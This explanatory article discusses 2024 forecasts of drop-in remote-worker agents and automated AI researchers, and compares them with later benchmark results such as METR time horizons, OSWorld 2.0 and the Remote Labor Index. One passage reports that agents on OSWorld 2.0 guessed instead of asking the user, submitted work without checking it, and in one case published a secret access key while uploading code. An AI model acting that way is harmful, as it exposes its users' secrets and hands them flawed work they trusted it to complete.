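# The drop-in remote worker and the automated AI researcher in 2024 AI strategy writing

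## The 2024 essays and the terms they use

The drop-in remote worker and the automated AI researcher are two kinds of future AI system that writers on AI strategy described in 2024. A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer towards a goal) that a company takes on much as it would a new employee. The agent goes through onboarding, uses ordinary work software and completes projects lasting several weeks on its own. An automated AI researcher can do the full job of a researcher or engineer at a leading AI laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave both ideas their best-known form in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays published in June 2024.

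If the drop-in remote worker existed, employers could use software to fill any job that a person can do from home. The automated AI researcher would speed up AI progress itself. It would do the work of the people at AI laboratories who find better algorithms, so it could help build its own successors, and progress would depend much less on how many able people a laboratory can hire. Strategy writers cared about this because a government that expects a decade of AI progress within a single year can plan quite differently from one that expects it to take the full ten years.

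### The texts

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, dates the release of "Situational Awareness" to 4 June 2024, gives its length as 165 pages, and notes that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Aschenbrenner wrote for people outside the laboratories who, in his view, had not noticed where the trends were heading, and he described the stakes in terms of national security and rivalry with China. The two chapters most relevant here are *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, and *From AGI to Superintelligence*, which describes what would follow once automated researchers, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, took over improving AI.

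Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* four months later. A blog note of 12 October, *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), already quotes the essay's central prediction, that AI could pack 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Amodei wanted to show a general readership what could go right. He mostly set aside when advanced AI would arrive and asked what the 5 to 10 years after its arrival might look like.

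Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype, and writes "powerful AI". His definition has features of both concepts. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, have every interface available to a person working virtually, carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would", and run in millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he clarified to Bloomberg that 2026 was the earliest date, not necessarily the most likely one.

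Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to AI that improves AI, while Amodei discussed it in a footnote. Amodei wrote that powerful AI would probably help to create still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence would become the limit. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he seemed to assume, without argument, that AI would stay only slightly above the best humans for years. He has since moved closer to Aschenbrenner's view. In his sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January 2026, Amodei repeats the 2024 definition almost word for word, but now writes that Anthropic may be only one to two years from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next.

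The third group of texts is slightly later. Eth and Davidson published *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* with the research organisation Forethought on 26 March 2025. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress caused by AI improving AI software, without more or better chips. Aschenbrenner had judged that the evidence favoured such an acceleration. Eth and Davidson tried to estimate it, starting from a system they call ASARA, which fully automates AI research and development.

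### Forerunners

The idea behind the automated researcher is about sixty years old. Aschenbrenner opens his second chapter with a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make". In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the idea a narrower form under the name PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He focused on whether AI could do the work that advances science and technology, regardless of its other abilities. Tom Davidson turned the question into a quantitative model of AI takeoff in 2023. According to the later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, his model covers software, hardware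 research, rising spending on compute, and the period in which AI automates only part of the work. Aschenbrenner's former employer, OpenAI, founded its Superalignment team in July 2023, a year before he published his forecast. The team's goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, a system that would work on keeping other AI systems under control.

### Effective compute and unhobbling

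A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train the model by feeding it enormous numbers of tokens and adjusting its internal values until it predicts the next token well. They measure the computation this takes in arithmetic operations, abbreviated as FLOP. Running the finished model is called inference, and each token it writes takes a little more computing power. Training largely determines what a model can do, while the computing power available for inference determines how many copies can run and how long each can work on a problem.

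A laboratory can get a better model by spending more FLOP or by finding a better algorithm. Suppose a new algorithm reaches the old performance with a tenth of the computing power. Aschenbrenner treats that as equivalent to owning ten times as many chips, and this lets him put both kinds of progress on one scale:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

He counts growth on this scale in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, half an OOM is roughly threefold, and five OOMs are a factor of 100,000. Because the two factors multiply, their OOMs add, so a hundredfold increase in chips and a tenfold gain in algorithms make three OOMs.

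"Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for a third kind of progress, in which developers let a model use abilities it already has. He gives the example of people who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most would fail, but would do much better with a scratchpad. Chain-of-thought prompting gave models a scratchpad by having them write out their reasoning before they answer. He also counts as unhobbling training on human ratings of a model's answers, access to tools such as a web browser, longer working memory for text, and "scaffolding", which is software that has a model plan, propose and criticise in separate steps.

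Aschenbrenner cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The base version of GPT-4 scored 5% on METR's set of agent tasks, and the version OpenAI released scored 20%. By 2024, tools, scaffolding and better post-training had raised the score to nearly 40% with the same base model. He also cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which found that on many benchmarks such techniques typically give the same gain as using 5 to 30 times more compute. He admits that unhobbling is hard to express in OOMs and guesses only that it is about as large as the other two.

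Critics have objected that his OOMs sometimes count FLOP, sometimes count algorithmic gains, and sometimes appear to stand for capability itself. The objection is fair about capability. Researchers can count operations and, at least for a fixed benchmark, estimate algorithmic gains. But the forecast also depends on how much more capable a model becomes with each OOM, which neither measurement shows.

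### Counting the OOMs to 2027

Aschenbrenner measured the growth between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, then asked how much to expect in the four years after GPT-4.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs "very likely", close to 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess about 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
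| Unhobbling, not counted in OOMs | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The figures for physical compute start from Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Over the previous decade and a half, the compute behind leading systems had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, mainly because companies spent more. Under Moore's law, chips had historically improved by only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade.

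The best evidence for the algorithmic trend, also about 0.5 OOM a year, comes from image recognition, where researchers published openly between 2012 and 2021. For language models, Epoch AI found a similar rate with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner adds that the inference cost of getting about half the answers right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years. He warns that this saving may not carry over to training.

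Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs is higher than the 4 OOMs that two trends of 0.5 OOM a year would give over four years. To reach 5, either algorithms must improve faster than their trend or compute must grow by about 3 OOMs, which on his figures means a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion. He called a cluster of that size plausible, but used "very likely" only for one costing tens of billions.

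Aschenbrenner compares GPT models to students to explain how more OOMs could lead to AGI. He describes GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler. If about 5 OOMs produced the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he argues, another 5 should produce a similar improvement, resulting in models that match or beat people with PhDs. Unhobbling would then add the abilities that GPT-4 lacked, turning such a model from a chatbot into something like a colleague, which he calls the drop-in remote worker.

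Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in "Situational Awareness" that "the error bars are large," and the uncertainty he discusses at most length is the supply of training data. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, has about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text in training helps only up to a point, so progress could stall if laboratories found no way around the shortage. Unhobbling might also fall short and produce expert chatbots rather than expert coworkers, or a breakthrough might bring AGI sooner than 2027. His second chapter also gives a looser schedule, in which the models of 2026 or 2027 might be an early version of the automated researcher, with full automation and a tenfold acceleration of algorithmic progress by 2028.

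He is uncertain how many OOMs AGI requires, but he expects the world to pass through OOMs unusually fast until about 2030. After that, he expects the size of the economy to limit spending growth and the easy gains from specialised chips to be gone. On this reasoning, if AGI does not arrive within 5 to 10 years, it may be a long way off.

Kannegieter disputed the ladder's comparison of GPT-4 to a high-schooler. He wrote that high-schoolers could do many jobs that GPT-4 could not, and that a high-schooler can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He cited GPT-4's poor arithmetic on five-digit numbers, but by January 2026 Amodei, whose company sells AI models, was describing systems that had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. The objection still holds because models and pupils have different strengths. A model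 can pass examinations that most pupils fail and still lack the reliability that employers take for granted in a teenager, so even a correct forecast of examination results would not establish which jobs a model can hold.

Kannegieter also complained that Aschenbrenner placed his caveats behind much more definite claims. Kannegieter contrasted the 2027 date with a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own only by 2060, though he noted concerns about who had answered it.

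### Which AGI?

Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" in more than one sense. Near the start of his first chapter, it means models that are as smart as PhDs or experts and can work beside people as coworkers. Near the end, he writes that the systems on course for 2027 will be able to automate basically all cognitive jobs, "all jobs that could be done remotely". Three paragraphs later, he complains that others are watering the term down and says he means a system that "could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer".

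Working as an expert coworker, doing everything an AI engineer does, and doing any remote job are different thresholds. An expert coworker can be very useful without replacing anyone. A system could also do all of an AI engineer's work, which is mostly in code and has experiments that return clear numbers, and still be a poor claims adjuster or recruiter. Critics have accused Leopold Aschenbrenner of switching between definitions as his argument requires, and they see the same switch in how he compares models to students at different school levels. Situational Awareness ranks GPT-2 as a preschooler because of a few things it could do with language, though any preschooler can learn new skills and GPT-2 could not set about learning anything. At the top of the scale, the automated researcher learns from every experiment its laboratory has ever run. The scale therefore starts by measuring performance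 on tasks and ends by measuring the ability to learn, and counting orders of magnitude (OOMs) does not explain how a model acquires that ability.

Aschenbrenner expects the automated AI researcher to come first and the automation of other work to follow. He allows that robotics might take longer and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine or law. But once AI can automate AI research, he argues, the automated engineers would solve the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. In the second chapter he says outright that only AI research needs automating.

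That makes the definitions compatible. But if other remote jobs are automated because automated researchers finish the task, then the claim about jobs depends on the claim about speed and should come true later. He also expects that unhobbling and a base model perhaps not much better than GPT-4 will be enough to produce the drop-in remote worker, without automated researchers. He never says which route the 2027 date for "all cognitive jobs" relies on.

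## What a drop-in remote worker had to be able to do

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner defines the drop-in remote worker as an agent that goes through onboarding, uses the company's software, messages colleagues on Slack and makes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. It can also take on a big project, do "the model-equivalent of a human going away for weeks", and finish without help.

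The weeks in that definition are the time a person would need, and the agent might finish in an afternoon. Aschenbrenner adds later in the chapter that the agent would plan, correct its own errors and know everything about the company it works for. He gives no success rate, which is an awkward gap because an agent that finishes half of its three-week projects would be much less useful than one that finishes nearly all of them.

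The models of 2024 were far from this. He wrote that they had no long-term memory, could hardly use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, knew nothing about the user's company and could not work alone on a problem for a day. He thought the missing pieces were onboarding, test-time compute and computer use. The nearest thing to a prototype he could name was Devin, a coding agent, and he admitted he did not know how well it worked in practice.

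### Onboarding

Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 had the raw intelligence to do a decent part of many people's jobs, but was like a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier. It had not read the company's documents or Slack history, talked to the team or spent time in the codebase. The same hire would be quite useful after a month. On this view, GPT-4 mainly lacked information that a company could supply.

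He proposed to supply it through very long context. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, including its own output. Text in the window doesn't change the model's weights, the internal values that training sets, so the information is lost when a new session starts with an empty window. GPT-3 had a window of about 2,000 tokens, and GPT-4 had 32,000 at its release. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in more than a million, enough for many company documents.

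His best evidence came from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Google's researchers put a dictionary and grammar materials for it into Gemini's context window, and the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person working from the same materials.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 blog post from Second Thoughts, argues that this is not the same as learning a job. People pick up skills while they work, whereas a language model stops learning when its training ends, so models do everything "in their first hour on the job". The post doubts that a context window can make up for this, because longer windows are expensive and people can set aside, retrieve and consolidate memories in ways that the models of 2025 could not. It also suggests that examples in the window may only prompt a model to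 recall things from its training.

The Kalamang result counts against that last suggestion, since Gemini can hardly have seen much Kalamang text before. But linguists had already recorded the language in a dictionary and a grammar. Much of what an employee learns in the first month, such as whom to ask about an odd invoice or which of two conflicting spreadsheets the team trusts, is not in any document, so a company cannot paste it into a context window.

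Second Thoughts points out a problem with splitting long projects among several agents or sessions, as developers often do. A programmer who finishes one piece of a project has working code and a slightly better understanding of the whole. After twenty pieces, that understanding may lead the programmer to rethink the design. If a fresh agent handles each piece and the company discards its memory afterwards, the understanding is lost.

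Aschenbrenner partly anticipated the objection. In the main text of "Situational Awareness" he offered long context as the solution to onboarding, but he acknowledged in a footnote that it leaves out a large part of how people learn. People turn what they have just read into lasting skill by practising, he wrote, and models had no equivalent way to move what they learned in context back into their weights. He hoped this would be fixed by synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success.

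Developers have since built systems that do move experience into the weights. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng, describes agents that operate desktop and web software. When an agent keeps failing at a task, the system stores procedures that worked and reuses them in later attempts. It also saves the state of the software at verified milestones, so a new attempt can start from one of them. Successful attempts then become training data for the next version of the model.

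This answers part of the footnote. But the developers train the model centrally, on more than four million recorded interaction steps across dozens of applications. This is more like training for a whole occupation than one employee's first month at one firm. Second Thoughts describes a further problem with pooling lessons from many employers. An AI apprentice in an accountancy practice would learn confidential facts about clients along with the accounting, and somebody would have to keep those facts out of the shared model. Chatbots can also now keep some memory between conversations. An agent can use stored notes to look up what happened last week, but the notes alone do not make it better at the work.

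### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computing power that a trained model uses while working on a task. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens. He converted tokens into working time by treating each token as a word of internal monologue and assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week.

| Tokens the model can use coherently | Equivalent human working time | Increase in test-time compute |
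|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | Where ChatGPT stood in 2024 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 OOMs |

The arithmetic works. At 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week comes to 100 × 60 × 40 = 240,000 tokens. Half an hour is 3,000 tokens, four hours are 24,000, and 2.4 million tokens last ten weeks. (Aschenbrenner uses the same 100 tokens a minute later to count how many human-equivalents a laboratory could run.)

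The conversion doesn't show whether the tokens are useful. A person who spends a week making no progress also produces 240,000 tokens of thought. Aschenbrenner recognized that this was the difficulty. He noted that the longer context windows of 2024 let models read a great deal, but that a model writing at length would go off track or get stuck. He thought relatively small changes might be enough, perhaps "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) to teach a model to check its work, make plans and search among possible solutions. He was more cautious in a footnote, where he wrote that the internet holds very few records of a person's complete train of thought during a month-long project, so models had never had the chance to learn this skill and would need a new kind of training to acquire it. Some early readers objected that keeping a model on track was the whole problem, and that he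 had only restated it.

The objection did not last long, because the forecast soon proved right about the direction. OpenAI launched o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, within months of the essay, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits Aschenbrenner with predicting a category of model that did not yet exist. Dubach grants that a sceptic would point to the better information available inside the San Francisco laboratories, as Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI only in the spring of 2024.

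#### The trade-off in Hex

Aschenbrenner used a result from Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, to guess how much the extra thinking might be worth. Jones trained about 200 small neural networks to play the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns games by playing against itself. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is ahead. A tree search then explores what might follow from those moves, and each position it examines, called a node, takes some computing power.

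A developer can therefore improve a Hex program by training the network for longer or by having the program search more positions before each move. Jones varied both and looked for combinations that played equally well. On a 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times more compute needed about fifteen times less search. Fifteen is roughly 10 to the power of 1.2, so 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute could replace 1 OOM of training compute.

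Aschenbrenner applied this ratio to language models. He reasoned that if a similar relationship held outside Hex, four OOMs of extra test-time compute, divided by 1.2, would be worth a little over three OOMs of training compute. He compared that very roughly to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Jones tested searches of between 1 and 512 nodes, a range of about 2.7 orders of magnitude, so a gain from 4 orders of magnitude would be an extrapolation even in Hex. The benefit to any one network also followed an S-shaped curve, so a fixed model eventually gained little from searching further. Hex also has exact rules, so a program can follow a line of play to the end and determine who won, whereas an agent drafting a market report has no such test and may use its extra tokens to build on an early mistake.

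Jones's explanation for the trade-off may apply more widely than his number. A search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. Similarly, in office work it takes less effort to think hard about today's problem than to prepare for every possible one. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. That is some evidence that Hex is not an exception, but it covers only two more board games and only the training side of the trade-off.

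#### What METR's time horizons show

METR has measured something much closer to Aschenbrenner's table. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% horizon is the length at which that curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, regardless of how long the agent works on them.

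*METR Benchmarking*, Metavert's secondary summary of the results, puts the horizon of leading models at about four minutes in early 2024, which agrees with the top row of Aschenbrenner's table. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, a figure METR corrected down from a higher one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The horizon was doubling about every 129 days.

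Going from four minutes to 16 hours is a 240-fold increase, or about 2.4 OOMs. By this measure, models had covered more than half the distance from minutes to months in a little over two years. A two-week project takes a person 80 hours, which is five times the 16-hour horizon. At 129 days per doubling, the horizon would grow fivefold in about ten months. His 2027 date therefore looks reasonable for two-week software projects, if the trend holds and a 50% success rate is good enough.

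A 50% success rate would not be enough for most employers. A company that gives an employee a three-week project usually expects better than 80%, and an agent's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. An agent with even odds on a 16-hour task then has odds of 2 to 1 on an 8-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 4-hour task, so its 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 4 hours. The real ratio depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

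The steps in the table may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is partly why models got through the early part of Aschenbrenner's table. Above 30 minutes, difficulty does rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so Fithian's result gives no reason to expect each further step to be harder than the last.

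Second Thoughts expects longer projects to keep demanding new skills. Someone starting a two-month project might reasonably spend two weeks building prototypes or taking a course, which would make no sense for a task due on Friday. Training may also get harder, because a model that learns only whether an attempt succeeded gets about one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt took a month. Milestones like those in the NorthCUA system can give feedback earlier, where someone can define them and check them automatically.

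METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set by a third, to 228, and doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. That still left only 31 of these long tasks, too few to reliably measure a horizon of 16 hours or more. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks in the new set. Models kept improving on work that software can check automatically, but did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

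Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the difference, because it works best when a computer can quickly tell success from failure, as in coding and mathematics, and much office work offers no such signal. Measurements inside companies also give shorter horizons than METR's. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of such tasks unaided in October 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in practice.

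### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner considered computer use the most straightforward of his three ingredients. He expected that once models could handle images as well as text, developers would let them use a computer as a person does. The models would join Zoom calls, send email, read shared documents and work in ordinary applications. He added that long tasks would also need the test-time compute described above.

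A computer-use agent typically works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and receives a new screenshot showing the result. It may also write code or call a program directly, which is often faster, but many office applications have functions that can only be used through the screen.

He has largely proved right about short tasks. The original OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), and a typical one takes a person about two minutes. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of that benchmark.

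Agents did much worse on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's old reimbursement portal, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and recovers the employee's details from a previous report. A new email that changes the claim may arrive while the agent is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, played by another model, before submitting anything.

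XLANG Lab scored each task in two ways. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets, with about 27 checkpoints in an average task. Full completion requires all of them. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the definitions formally. If task *i* has a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the partial result is the average of all the *s*ᵢ, and the full-completion result is the share of tasks for which *s*ᵢ = 1. The main results from June, with a limit of 500 steps per task, were these:

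| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 186,000 | about $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 63,000 | about $7 |

Opus 4.8 earned more than half of the available credit and finished about one task in five. An employer would have paid roughly $350 in model costs for each completed task.

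These results also count against Aschenbrenner's token table, because a model that can produce a week's worth of tokens plainly cannot be relied on to do a week's work. At 100 tokens a minute, 224,000 tokens correspond to 37 hours of human thought, nearly a workweek, and Opus 4.8 used that many on tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. The comparison is rough, because an agent's output includes code and commands as well as reasoning. Using more tokens also didn't help much with finishing tasks. Opus 4.8 used six times as many as GPT-5.5 and scored five points higher on partial credit and less than eight points higher on full completion.

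Models also completed fewer of the longer tasks. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes. METR's figures of 12 and 16 hours are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and from software tasks. OSWorld 2.0 tasks require a model to gather facts from applications, old records and incoming messages, and a model that misses one checkpoint fails the task.

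The agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They rarely failed because they clicked in the wrong place. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Some also did damage. In one case, an agent could upload a code repository as instructed and publish a secret access key with it.

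The scores have risen since June. *OSWorld 2*, the company Steel.dev's list of mostly self-reported results, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a partial score of 77.9% and full completion of 41.7%. It gives GPT-6 Astra a partial score of 72.6% on an offline subset of 82 of the 108 tasks. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on modified tasks with modified grading, so part of the rise may come from those changes. Even by Anthropic's own figures, the model left more than half of the tasks incomplete.

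The same gap between partial and complete work appears in *CLASHarness* (2026), which measures how agents handle conflicts between multiple computer-using agents. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a mean score of 66.8%, but it fully passed only 28.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 23.5% at its low thinking setting and 25.2% at high, a difference within the margin of error.

How much a missed checkpoint matters depends on the job. If the agent has prepared an expense claim and left one field blank, a colleague can fix it in a minute, and strict scoring makes the agent look worse than it is. If it has entered the wrong amount and submitted the claim, somebody has to find the error before correcting it. Aschenbrenner's worker completes the project independently, so full completion is the fairer test of whether an agent meets his definition. Partial scores are more useful for judging an assistant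 whose work a person will check.

### How good the base model had to be

If a base model only "somewhat better" than GPT-4 is enough, as Aschenbrenner expected, the drop-in remote worker could arrive even if progress in base models slowed down. (A base model is what comes out of the initial training on text, before any unhobbling.)

Nobody has directly tested his expectation by taking a base model from 2023 and giving it all the later training in reasoning and computer use. The indirect evidence favours him, at least on size. Second Thoughts cited an estimate that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters (adjustable internal values), and in August 2025 could not say with confidence that anyone had deployed a larger model since. The NorthCUA team reports that training on recorded computer work enables its model with 397 billion parameters to beat, on OSWorld-Verified, rival models with more than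 a trillion. In mid-2026, the AI commentator Zvi judged in *Claude Opus 5* that most tasks did not need the largest class of model.

A smaller model can still be much better, because developers have also improved their data and algorithms. One way to look for such improvement is to test what models can answer without writing out any reasoning, as *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does with 43 benchmarks ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold in the three years after GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra appears to have gone further. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, it scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5.

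Later training also affects immediate answers, so this is an imperfect measure of the base model. But an eightfold gain is hard to call "somewhat better". It is also far smaller than the growth in METR's horizons, where agents may reason and use tools. METR uses different tasks, though, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. Most likely, unhobbling contributed more than better base models did, as Aschenbrenner expected, but the base models also improved more than he thought necessary.

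Whether unhobbling can do the rest depends on why agents fail at long tasks. Some failures, such as skipping a final check or guessing instead of asking, look like bad habits, which reinforcement learning is good at changing. XLANG Lab leans toward this view and expects progress to depend less on larger models than on agents that keep track of the whole task and catch their own mistakes. Keeping track may be the harder of the two, since the agents did worst when they had to work out facts that no instruction stated, follow many items at once and notice when an earlier fact had changed. People do this all day in ordinary office jobs, but it is not yet clear whether current models can learn it with more practice or whether it requires a better underlying model.

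## Whether such a worker could simply be dropped into a company

Companies know how to take on people but are much less sure how to adopt a language model, so someone usually has to redesign a workflow before the company profits from one. In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner calls this tedious work "schlep" and expects every model before the drop-in remote worker to need a lot of it. The drop-in worker would need very little, because a company would give it an existing job.

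### The sonic boom

Aschenbrenner inferred from this difference that companies might well take longer to build around the intermediate models than laboratories would take to finish unhobbling them. In that case, most of the value of the intermediate models would still be unused when the full substitute arrived, and the economic value of AI would rise abruptly. He called this a "sonic boom" effect, presumably because a listener on the ground hears nothing of a supersonic aircraft until its noise arrives all at once.

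Suppose an insurer starts rebuilding its claims department around a model that can read forms but cannot follow a case to the end. It has to connect the model to old databases, write rules for handing cases back to staff, and retrain the staff. The work will take three years, but after two, an agent comes on sale that handles a case just as a claims adjuster does. The insurer can abandon the rebuild and use the agent instead. Having gained almost nothing from the first model, it saves most of the department's salaries within months of adopting the agent.

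He hedged the forecast, writing that the jump "could be somewhat discontinuous". Elsewhere in the chapter he expects the value that models generate to grow tenfold every year or two, which would be extremely fast but would not require a jump. He predicted slow adoption before the substitute arrives, so that doesn't count against his forecast, but it would count against it if companies took years to integrate an agent that could do the whole job.

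The one-paragraph passage depends on several unstated assumptions about companies. Employers have to be able to replace a remote worker without changing the rest of the firm. One agent has to do the whole job, because a job that is nine-tenths automated still needs a person and a way to pass work between that person and the agent. Employers also have to give the agent the same access a human colleague would have to email, shared files and perhaps the company's money.

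### Tests on paid remote work

Freelance work offers the most direct evidence on whether an agent can complete a whole piece of paid work, because clients already buy it by the project. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects, most from Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

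An agent receives the client's brief and input files and hands in finished work. Three human evaluators then compare this work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

The best agent in the first round, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Their successes also tended to be cheap projects. The 2.5% of projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value.

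Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* has a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%.)

Part of the rise comes from a more generous test. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their budget as $30 per project. By the time of Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second "critic" agent that sent unsatisfactory work back for revision. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit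 and more software, and it scored only 3.75%. The three newest models also scored far apart under broadly similar conditions, so better models probably explain much of the gain.

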